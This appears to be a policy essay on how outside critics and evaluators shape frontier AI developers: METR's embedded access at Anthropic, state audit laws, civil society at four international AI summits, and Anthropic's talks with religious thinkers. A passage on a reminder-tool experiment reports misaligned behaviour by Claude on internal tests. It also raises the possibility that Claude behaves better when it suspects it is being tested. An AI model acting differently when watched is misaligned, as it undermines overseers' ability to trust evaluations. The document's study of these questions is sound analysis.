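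Supporters of embedding reply that outsiders can't check many safety claims any other way. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that much of the evidence is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret. Having evaluators work on site can also protect secrets better than sending the material to them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and probed its public systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

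Anthropic's August risk report shows what deep access can reveal. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but outsiders could not have known how close the estimate was to two without seeing the private report.

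Evaluators with deep access still need to trust the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026, the paper concluded that nobody could yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Embedded evaluators can check documents against data and interviews, which makes lying harder, but they may not know about a document that nobody mentions.

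The two sides disagree mainly about who should control access. Kalkar and her colleagues also want evaluators to see technical records and interview staff. They would let the evaluator decide what it needs, have an oversight body check that the request is proportionate, and send disputes to an arbitrator whose decision would bind the company. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information.

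Meta's research on the 2020 US election shows that good work can still depend on a company's consent. Meta let outside academics study Facebook and Instagram together with its own researchers. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over their papers. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project independently, concluded in *Science* in 2023 that the research was trustworthy but that the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission", was not a model for future collaborations.

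The phrase also describes METR's position at Anthropic. METR took no pay and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided whether the assessment would happen and how much of the evidence the public would see. METR had one advantage over Meta's academics, who relied on the company's employees to handle the raw data. People who work inside a company for weeks are more likely to discover what to ask for. But Anthropic and OpenAI can both decline to renew their permission.

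### When the law sets the terms

Illinois has taken away part of that choice with SB 315, enacted in July 2026. From 2028, the law requires large developers of the most advanced AI to have an independent outside audit every year, even if they disliked the previous year's findings. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer.

The developer may not have to keep the same auditor each year, however. The law requires it to "annually retain a third party", as Charnock and colleagues quote it, which leaves the choice with the company. Kalkar and colleagues found no official body in the law to decide who is qualified. An auditor with no shares in the developer and no other business with it could still want the contract again, so the problem they see in credit ratings could arise here too.

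The audit covers compliance with the section of the law that makes developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. How much the audit restrains a company may therefore depend partly on how demanding the company makes its own plan. A school also can't use the audit to judge whether a particular AI tutor is any good.

Under California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, a state agency will designate evaluation organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want the status must obtain it by 2028. Designation could help the public tell serious evaluators from friendly ones, and developers may want the credibility of a designated evaluator's approval. But the law doesn't require developers to hire a designated evaluator, so those that expect a bad result can choose not to.

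The two laws could work well together if developers met their Illinois obligation by hiring organisations that California had designated. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would combine the two ideas by requiring very large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed through the Commerce Department. The version that Kalkar and colleagues describe dates from July 2026, and the bill had not become law by early December.

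Kalkar and her colleagues also propose that a separate administrator, rather than the company, choose the evaluator. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, much as American drug companies pay fees that help fund the regulator's review of their medicines. The administrator would use the fund to pay the evaluator for completing the work, whatever its conclusions. The evaluator would then have no reason to please the developer in the hope of another contract, though it might want to please the administrator.

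Legal powers don't make people immune to the pressures of working closely with a company. American bank examiners have long had a legal right to inspect banks on site, but Kwak found that regulators still sided with banks before the financial crisis. Still, examiners can ask awkward questions without worrying that the bank will refuse the next inspection. METR's staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have no such protection under the Illinois law until its audits begin in 2028.

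## Do critics at AI summits affect what is agreed?

Governments host the international AI summits and write the guest lists, so developers don't choose which critics attend, as they do with evaluators. The four summits so far were held at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), in Seoul (May 2024), in Paris (February 2025) and in New Delhi (February 2026). Some critics attended each summit, but there is no public evidence that any clause of a declaration or company commitment came from a critic's proposal.

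Developers have good reasons to attend. An executive who sits with ministers looks like a partner in making policy, and a voluntary promise made at a summit can ease the pressure on legislators to pass a law. Critics' attendance makes the result look more widely accepted, even if they objected throughout. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, argues that "the legitimation of voluntary regimes can create the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before.

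Host governments also have their own aims. In *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities*, Komaitis (2025) compares hosting a summit to hosting the Olympics because it raises a country's profile. In *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Sinha (2026) argues that France and India ran their summits as trade events, mainly to attract private investment in domestic AI. A government trying to attract investors has little reason to give those investors' critics a large role.

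A critic can attend a summit, speak at it, help set its agenda, or help draft what governments and companies sign. Attendance is the easiest of these to grant and the least likely to change the agreed text, but organisers' headline figures usually measure attendance.

### Bletchley Park, 2023

The British government planned for about 100 people, split roughly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society (campaign groups, unions and other non-governmental bodies), according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The government's list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 academic and civil-society bodies and 40 from industry. Some of the 46, such as the British Academy, rarely criticize AI companies, and one, Cohere for AI, was the research arm of a company on the industry list.

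Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on speculative dangers from the most advanced systems. They were more worried about people already losing jobs because of an algorithm's decision or being unfairly profiled when they applied for a loan. They wanted the communities most exposed to such harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

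The letter almost certainly came too late to change the guest list or the declaration. But the government did not exclude everyone who objected, since the AI Now Institute and Mozilla both signed the letter and attended the summit.

According to AI Now, organisers have consistently reserved the second day of these summits for closed conversations between governments and industry, with very few people from civil society present. Its executive director, Amba Kak, was one of three civil-society representatives at the Bletchley table, according to the AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. By her own record in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak 2023), she warned ministers and executives in the closed session that a few companies were gaining more control over the economy and social institutions.

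Twelve of the civil-society participants issued a joint statement, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They asked for laws requiring independent tests at every stage of an AI system's development and use, and for regulators who could impose penalties. They also pointed out that they were a small and unrepresentative group.

The UK government told Parliament that 28 governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the risks of the most advanced AI and the need to act on them. Four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Kak praised this promise, but it was voluntary. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit: 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

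Critics who worried mainly about catastrophic risk had more reason to be pleased, because that was the summit's subject. The Future of Life Institute and the Centre for AI Safety both attended, and many civil-society organisations left enthusiastic, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. But several heads of leading AI companies had publicly expressed the same fears that year, so the choice of subject is weak evidence of critics' influence.

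### Seoul, 2024

The Seoul summit was smaller and more corporate. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists nine participants from academia and civil society and eighteen from industry. Leaders met by video on the first day. The Korea Times (2024) reported that South Korea had invited companies including Samsung, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Civil society joined the ministers' session on the second day.

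Before the Bletchley summit, campaigners rejected the idea that large technology companies should get "a forum to report to world leaders" on voluntary commitments, in The Citizens' *AI Summit Press Release* (2023). Companies had such a forum seven months later in Seoul, where a limited number of participants were to report on the first day how they were fulfilling the commitments made at Bletchley, according to the UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

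Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and others joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the main clauses. The companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and describe how they would keep risks below those thresholds.

Under the eighth clause, which concerns critics directly, companies should explain "how, if at all" governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing their models and safety plans. A company could comply by writing that no outsiders take part. This is much weaker than the legally required independent tests that the Bletchley group had wanted.

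The commitments may still have had some effect on companies. METR lists at least twelve that have published safety policies, and outsiders can hold them to those policies.

### Paris, 2025

France invited many more people. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report* describes almost 1,000 attendees from business, government and civil society on the first day, world leaders on the second, and a separate business day elsewhere in the city. The organisers also set up a steering committee and working groups with outside members, so critics had some part in preparing the summit. But according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), the groups' impact varied and access to the main summit was restricted.

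CSIS observed that companies and investors looked for business while everyone else seemed to be at a separate, very lively summit. Kak attended again, with her co-director Sarah Myers West. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, they complained that industry and governments were setting the terms of the AI race in closed conversations outside the summit.

The Paris statement called for AI that is accessible, trustworthy and sustainable, and for innovation without market concentration, according to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp, the directors of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated decisions, criticized the summit's "Big Tech party". But they also wrote that the debate about making AI itself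 sustainable had reached international politics and was "there to stay".

Groups worried about catastrophic risk were very disappointed by the Paris summit. The dangers they had discussed at Bletchley had grown as models improved, but the leaders there preferred to talk about faster progress. The host's different priorities probably mattered more than anything critics did, since these groups were no less expert or persuasive than they had been fifteen months earlier.

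### New Delhi, 2026

India opened its summit to the public, which no earlier host had done. It recorded 600,000 participants over five days in February, compared with more than 1,000 in Paris and about 100 at Bletchley. The government also sought outside views beforehand. It set up working groups and expert groups, according to Hickok and colleagues. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* describes an official preparatory event in December 2025, with over 200 participants in closed sessions and over 1,200 in public ones. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, invited campaign groups and others to hold events before the summit, and told them they could help shape its "deliberations and outcomes".

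The best count of who organised the programme comes from Apar Gupta, founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. The count, in Gupta's article *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), covers 793 public events. Gupta also posted it on the foundation's website, according to The Federal's *Will AI summit deliver outcomes benefiting Global South?* (2026).

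| Organisers | Share of events | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Central and state government bodies | about 40% | 317 |
| Multinational companies and industry associations | about 35% | 278 |
| Everyone else | about 25% | 198 |

Even if civil society organised only some of the two hundred events, it had far more than at any earlier summit. The count covers organisers but not speakers, so critics may also have spoken at government and industry events. But the most prestigious sessions included a roundtable for chief executives and a plenary for leaders, and Gupta found no equivalent for unions or human rights groups. In what Gupta called a rough keyword analysis, words such as "accountability", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of high-level plenaries.

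People who took part say civil society could not get in at all on one day. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, report that organisers excluded civil-society organisations from the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies were there. Hickok and colleagues describe the same exclusion on 19 February, the date on the summit's declaration, when India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, addressed heads of state and executives. Security doesn't explain why organisers admitted executives but not campaigners, though it is an ordinary reason to restrict access to a hall full of national leaders.

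The figure of 600,000 is compatible with these complaints, because a government can admit hundreds of thousands of people to an exhibition and still close the meeting where leaders and companies talk. Critics who did get to speak were sometimes given a poor slot. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, welcomed the summit's openness but criticized the exclusion of civil society. She was speaking on a panel that organisers had put in a far-off room, in the last session of the last day.

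### The case for New Delhi

The most substantial evidence of wider access comes from MAP-AI, a project to broaden participation in decisions about AI. Its partners are the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights groups, and a research centre at National Law University Delhi. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* reports that the project paid for four dozen academics and civil-society experts, mostly from poorer countries, to travel to the summit. Nearly 300 people came to its forum on 16 February, and more than 400, including officials and company staff, to a public meeting the next day, which India recognised as an official satellite event.

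Hickok and colleagues credit India with creating new ways to take part, particularly for researchers from outside the rich countries, but say that this participation "did little to connect academic and civil society discussions to actual decision-making". Their criticism is persuasive because they work for the two partners, give India credit for what it did, and had more reason than most to speak well of the arrangements, since India had given their own event official status. They describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly ask civil society to speak but keep it out of setting the agenda and making decisions.

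Some supporters think summits are valuable simply because they bring people together. M.K. Dutta, who directs an AI centre at Amity University, told The Federal that bringing everyone together was "a major impact", partly because innovators without money could meet investors. That may well be true, and a researcher from Kenya might also find allies in Brazil. Research on voluntary standards in other industries also found that they helped with dialogue and learning, but not with holding companies to account.

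### When did India settle the text?

Nothing said at the 793 events or at MAP-AI's two meetings changed the substance of the New Delhi declaration. On 10 February, six days before the summit opened, officials in Brussels sent EU member states a revised draft (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). The final text (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026) differs from that draft only in small points of grammar and spelling.

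The same is true of anything the chief executives said that week. But companies of their size can usually reach ministers at other times, which is much harder for most campaign groups. The draft was already a revision, so critics may have influenced an earlier version, but no public record shows whether they did.

The declaration contains the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions human rights or civil society. Governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" on security. The declaration was easier to sign because it required little of its signatories, and about 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris.

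Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* called for nearly the opposite: binding rules that prohibit uses of AI incompatible with human rights, and ways for the public to take part in decisions. India, the host, got more of what it wanted. Sinha reported during the summit that companies had announced several large investments, and that India expected more than $200 billion over the next two years.

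### Looking for a critic's clause

Several things that governments or companies agreed at the summits do resemble something critics had asked for. The table sets out the best candidates.

| What the summit produced | A similar demand from critics | Other likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: developers agree to tests before release | Twelve participants call for laws requiring independent tests | Governments wanted the tests themselves, and the group published its demand only as the summit opened |
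| Seoul: companies agree to set risk thresholds | METR promotes policies of this kind in 2023 | Some developers had already adopted such policies |
| Paris: governments favour avoiding market concentration | Kak warns ministers about it at Bletchley | France wanted room for its own AI companies |
| New Delhi: companies agree to work on tests across languages and cultures | The Bletchley group wants AI studied where people use it | India sought the commitment, and companies wanted Indian users |

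The Seoul thresholds come closest to showing that critics at a summit affected what was agreed. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the commitments as a request for responsible scaling policies, which set out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. METR was promoting these policies in September 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, which attended Bletchley. But Anthropic published its own policy the same month, and companies could just as easily have copied the idea from Anthropic. If METR deserves some of the credit, it is for developing the idea beforehand, and its parent organisation's attendance at Bletchley may have made no difference.

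The New Delhi commitment on languages is a weaker example of critics affecting what is agreed. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes a promise to develop tests for "under-represented languages and cultural contexts". Researchers from poorer countries have good reason to want these tests, but so do companies, because a chatbot that works badly in Tamil or Marathi will lose customers.

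All of these links are much less clear than the one between Philadelphia's application and its residents' text. Governments negotiate the declarations privately and seldom publish drafts, so a declaration could include a critic's proposal without any public record of its source.

Outside experts did write one important document. At Bletchley, the British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has become one of the best-known people warning of its dangers. According to Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, 100 experts wrote the 298-page report, with support from more than 30 nations. The experts had real control over the text, but the report reviews the evidence and doesn't commit anyone to anything. Wildeford thinks France, which hosted the 2025 summit, was wrong to dismiss the report.

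### Plans for Geneva, 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, names Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the CERN physics laboratory, as the government's delegate. The government has set aside nearly 6 million francs to organise the summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

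The Swiss began consulting more than fourteen months before the summit. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) combines the results of an open call with those of an invitation-only roundtable on 1 April 2026, which two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate. In August, the government announced two priorities, seizing the opportunities of AI and making its use trustworthy. These are broad enough to leave critics something to argue for. A series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" will include consultations open to civil society.

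Switzerland has also publicly committed to the principle. In July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about 40 countries at a UN meeting on AI governance and called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). India's declaration endorsed a multi-stakeholder approach too, so the phrase alone gives little assurance that critics will affect what is agreed.

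Alanoca and Okolo want civil society to help design the Geneva agenda, and want financial support for people who can't afford to stay in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. Hickok and colleagues ask for a standard way to collect outside proposals and a way to track what happens to promises between summits. The Swiss could go further by publishing the proposals they receive and a draft of any declaration while there is still time to change it.

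## What has come of company dialogues with religious leaders and sceptics?

An AI company's private talks with critics are harder for outsiders to judge than a summit, which ends with a text they can compare with what critics asked for. Nobody has to sign anything in private talks, and often only the company knows what it did with the advice. Anthropic's dialogues with religious thinkers, which began in autumn 2025, are unusually well documented because many participants later spoke to reporters. The dialogues led to at least one experiment on Claude, the company's AI model. They also made many guests more willing to believe that Claude might be conscious, so the company influenced its critics as well.

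### Two days in San Francisco

In late March 2026, Anthropic invited about 15 Christians to its headquarters from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business, according to a Washington Post article that Business Report reprinted as *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026). The guests included Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame; Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest in Silicon Valley; and Brian Patrick Green, who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University. Anthropic chose the guests, partly by asking contacts for names.

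Sullivan recalled in ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026) that staff first explained in lay terms how their models work, and the guests then responded. The questions ranged from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use a chatbot to help them learn to read. The group also discussed how Claude should talk to people who are grieving or might harm themselves, how it should regard being shut down, and whether it could be a "child of God".

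Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister, runs AI and Faith, a group that brings religious thinking into debates about AI. In the group's *Near the Room Where it Happens*, he describes hearing about messages in which Claude seemed to despair, such as "I am broken. I cannot fix this." Staff thought abuse from users could lead to such messages, and they were visibly pained by the abuse.

The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which let guests disclose what people had discussed but not who had been there, unless those people identified themselves. The rule is fairly generous for a private meeting, and Cootsona published under it. But it makes influence harder to trace, because outsiders can't link a particular guest's idea to a later decision unless somebody discloses the connection.

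Green told the Post that some guests had at first wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. They had reason to, because Anthropic was fighting the Trump administration in court over the company's refusal to let the military use Claude without restrictions, and the president's allies accused it of lobbying for rules that would hurt smaller firms. Christian leaders could have vouched for Anthropic to conservatives who would have dismissed praise from Silicon Valley. Anthropic could have gained such support without asking for it, and the Post did not report that the company asked.

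### Did sincerity matter?

All four participants who spoke to the Post thought that Anthropic sincerely wanted outside views. Its staff admitted how much they did not know, and Cootsona heard one say, "We can't answer these big questions ourselves." Another participant said that some senior staff were visibly affected when they reflected on what their work might lead to. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Green rejected the charge of ethics washing. He argued that religious thinkers would quickly spot a pretence and that the company would struggle to recover from the backlash.

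The guests were probably right about the people they met. But they spent most of their time with the interpretability team, which studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, and these researchers' sincerity is little evidence of how the company makes commercial decisions. Being heard also tends to make people think well of a procedure, as Lind, Kanfer and Earley found.

Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, doubts that it makes sense to ask whether executives mean what they say. She suggests looking instead at what companies do and what their business model encourages. The participants' own accounts show why this is the better test. Green remembered that the group wasn't sure what to do with "this information now that we have it". Cootsona realized that there was "no single room" where people make decisions about AI. He also doubted that religious advisers had enough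 technical and ethical skill to make flawless decisions, even if Anthropic did everything they suggested.

Participants understood that one aim was to improve Claude's constitution, a 29,000-word statement of the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The company had published the current version in January, so the March guests can only have influenced a later one. Earlier advisers had a better chance of shaping the January text. Anthropic lists three Catholic thinkers among the contributors, including Bishop Paul Tighe, a Vatican official, according to National Catholic Reporter (2026). The list doesn't show what any of them changed. Anthropic could show this by publishing their comments beside the relevant drafts.

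### The reminder experiment

In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published on 19 May 2026, Anthropic named one concrete result, which came from a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. Participants kept returning to the role of other people in moral development. For example, a person under pressure to act against their values can turn to a mentor as an external conscience.

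Anthropic's researchers wondered whether something similar might help a model. They gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a brief reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude used it right before consequential actions, often noting that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision-making process, misaligned behaviour became markedly less common on several internal tests.

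The company published no figures and did not name the tests. It had not yet worked out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect, though it planned to share more results soon. Adding a condition in which Claude pauses but reads something neutral would separate the two. The table gives invented results for two possible explanations.

| What happens before Claude acts | Misaligned runs if the reminder matters most | Misaligned runs if the pause matters most |
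|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| A pause with neutral text | 18% | 9% |
| A pause with the ethical reminder | 8% | 8% |

Without the middle row, the test would show the same fall in both cases, from 20% to 8%. If the pause mattered most, the scholars' idea of an external conscience would have added little to the ordinary advice to stop and think. A third possibility is that an ethical reminder makes Claude suspect that someone is testing it, in which case its behaviour might improve less in ordinary work.

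This is fairly good evidence that outsiders influenced Anthropic's research, since the conversation came first and the company credits it with the idea. Anthropic might have tried something like this anyway, because it already trained Claude to criticise and revise its answers against written principles. It also had an interest in showing that its dialogues were productive. Running an experiment commits a company to very little. Anthropic did not announce that it had added the tool to the version of Claude its customers use, or that the results had affected any release.

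### An Anthropic founder at the Vatican

Six days later, Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical about AI. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative documents a pope can issue. Christopher Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who leads the interpretability team, sat among cardinals and theologians at the presentation and gave a speech. A senior Vatican source told National Catholic Reporter that the Church had not usually invited outsiders to such events, and that the invitation expressed a desire to participate more fully in dialogue about AI.

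In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that every leading AI developer, including Anthropic, faces incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He mentioned commercial pressure, the race to stay at the front of research, geopolitics, pride and ambition. He therefore asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". He also asked the Church to consider how the world's poor could share in the gains from AI, what human flourishing would look like once AI was everywhere, and what AI models really are.

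This was candid for a company founder speaking in front of the pope, but Olah made no specific promise on Anthropic's behalf, such as to give the Church access to the company's records or to answer its criticisms. His argument also supports more than dialogue. If incentives can distort the judgement of well-meaning people, they can also distort their choice of critics, so somebody outside the company needs the power to make it listen.

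The pope made much the same point in the encyclical. *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death'* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026) reports that he called for "robust legal frameworks" and independent oversight. He repeatedly criticized the concentration of data and power in a few private hands, and wrote that "a more moral AI is not enough" if only a few people decide what is moral. That criticism applies directly to Anthropic, which decides what goes into Claude's constitution even when it consults bishops and rabbis.

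Some critics took Olah's presence as a papal stamp of approval for Anthropic. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, compared it to a papal audience with a head of state, which recognises someone's importance without endorsing them. Boyd's reading fits the event better, because the pope criticised the industry in both the text and his speech. But many people will have seen only a photograph of the pope shaking Olah's hand, and Anthropic could benefit from that photograph without misrepresenting anything.

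Véliz worries instead that religious language can inspire a tribal mentality that is hard to reason with, and can help leaders win obedience from their followers. Olah's speech offers some support for this. He compared making AI models to "bringing a fictional character to life", which Hale (2026), in *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV's AI Encyclical*, thought sounded too much like the Christian doctrine of the Incarnation. But Olah also told the audience that he did not know what his team's findings meant, and people who demand obedience do not usually admit such uncertainty.

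McGuire, the Silicon Valley priest, argued for taking part. He told reporters after the launch that people in the industry were worried, perhaps even frightened, by what they were developing and had asked for partnership. Refusing them would be "morally reprehensible", he said, and anyone who wanted to influence the technology had to do so now. The urgency is real, but partnership can take other forms. The Church could have advised Anthropic privately and launched its encyclical without anyone from the company on stage.

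### Who persuaded whom?

Four months after the launch, an investigation by Elizabeth Dias of The New York Times showed that the relationship had been more strained than it looked. Olah had read an advance copy of the encyclical and was so worried by its firm stance against AI consciousness that he proposed withdrawing, according to the passage quoted in Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious*. He went ahead because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns, according to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026). Once in Rome, he and his team privately lobbied the pope's advisers to take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously.

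The lobbying did not change the encyclical, which still states in paragraph 99 that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain". The pope had signed it on 15 May, ten days before the launch, so it was probably too late to change. At the launch, Olah said that his team had found internal states in AI models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease".

The episode is slight evidence that Olah was sincere, because someone who only wanted publicity would have had little reason to consider giving up a place beside the pope over a question about consciousness. The subject of the reported quarrel, Claude's nature, is also revealing. Anthropic could more easily accept a call for regulation, which applied to its competitors too.

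Anthropic had more success with its other guests. Dias interviewed Olah and 20 religious and philosophical thinkers for the investigation, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). She found that the meetings were meant both to learn how centuries of moral thought might help in training Claude and to raise the possibility that AI could be conscious. Many of the thinkers arrived sceptical about AI consciousness. Some remained uneasy, but many left ready to take the question seriously, and at least a few became converts.

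Green had said that consciousness wasn't central to the March meeting. Both may be right, since Dias's account covers months of meetings and calls. At a dinner in April, for instance, Rabbi Mois Navon, a former computer engineer who wrote a dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness, concluded that Olah's team were relating to Claude "like a conscious being".

The guests learned about research they hadn't seen, which may have given them good reasons to reconsider, so it would be unfair to treat every change of mind as co-optation. It is also unclear whether Anthropic gains commercially from persuading people that Claude is conscious. The idea makes the product sound remarkable, but if Claude had feelings, Anthropic might have expensive duties to it.

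Participants were still poorly placed to form an independent judgement, because Anthropic chose the guests, supplied the evidence and explained what it might mean. After the April dinner, at an expensive restaurant in San Francisco, they took home a handwritten thank-you note, a mug and a bound copy of Claude's constitution. David Decosimo, a theologian at the University of North Carolina, complained that the company had been "wining & dining them to the max" while binding them with non-disclosure agreements. Such hospitality is unlikely to settle anyone's view of machine consciousness, but Kwak's account of the bloggers at the US Treasury suggests that even cookies can soften a critic.

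Anthropic required many participants to sign non-disclosure agreements covering its unpublished research, which is a more serious problem than the food. A theologian who says that the evidence changed her mind may be unable to show it to colleagues who could find a flaw in it. People may then trust her new opinion because of her reputation, even though it has not had the scrutiny that scholars' claims normally get. Anthropic could solve much of this by publishing the research it shows to guests, or by letting them discuss it with a few outside specialists.

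### The Faith-AI Covenant

Other developers have approached religious groups. Representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have met the Vatican, and Microsoft has been particularly active in outreach. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI joined other companies and faith leaders in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva organisation that works on problems such as extremism and human trafficking, arranged it and expected to hold more in cities including Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. The participants included Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Mormon groups, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*.

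Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive and a partner in the project, hopes it will eventually produce norms that companies will abide by. Such norms would be more useful than a conversation because outsiders could check whether companies followed them, but in May they were still only planned. Shields also argued that "regulation can't keep up", whereas the pope wanted strong laws. A voluntary covenant, like a promise made at a summit, could help companies put off those laws.

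Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, was blunter about such meetings, saying, "At best it's a distraction." Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that the meetings start from the assumption that companies will build these systems and cover only how to make them good. This is a strong criticism of the agenda, because a rabbi who thinks that nobody should build a more powerful Claude has little to contribute to a discussion of its character. But people who expect companies to go on building AI regardless can reasonably try to improve it.

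Religious advice is also hard to combine. Sam Altman said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. At Anthropic, Cootsona heard that a Catholic had suggested that Claude remind a despairing user that they are a child of God and can find a way back through repentance. A Buddhist thinker had answered that the problem is attachment, and that people have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate both views, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that.

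Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, thinks the trouble starts earlier, when companies treat religion as a rule book to extract principles from. That picture fits religions based on scripture, such as Christianity, Judaism and Islam, better than traditions whose followers don't mainly see them as systems of ethics. Some company staff may not know even the scriptural religions well. Hale recalls meeting someone who handled Catholic contacts for a leading developer and did not know what an encyclical was.

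These disagreements give the company more power. If 15 traditions offer different advice on what to say to a despairing user, a developer can choose the answer it likes best and truthfully report that religious experts suggested it. Van Maanen makes a similar complaint about companies that shop among ethical principles. A developer could guard against this by publishing the advice it rejected and its reasons for rejecting it.

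### Arguing with sceptics in public

Public debates avoid the secrecy of Anthropic's meetings, because anyone can hear what the sceptic says, but they are less likely to produce a commitment. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, for example, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, debated Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on whether AI research poses an existential threat. The motion was about AI in general, so LeCun could win or lose without saying what Meta would do differently. A debate on whether Meta should allow outside tests before each release would have made it harder for him to avoid making a promise.

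Written exchanges about a particular document can be more specific. In October 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to Nathan Calvin, who has worked for Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the response as part of the argument over the company's leaked draft AI bill. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and objected that it would override a lot of state law.

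The leak makes it unusually easy to check whether critics won a concession rather than just a reply from a chief executive, because outsiders have the text that Anthropic was working from before the critics weighed in. If a later version drops a clause that Calvin attacked, outsiders can compare the change with the objection. They would still have to rule out pressure from legislators, who read the same leak, as the cause.

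### Why companies rarely share decisions

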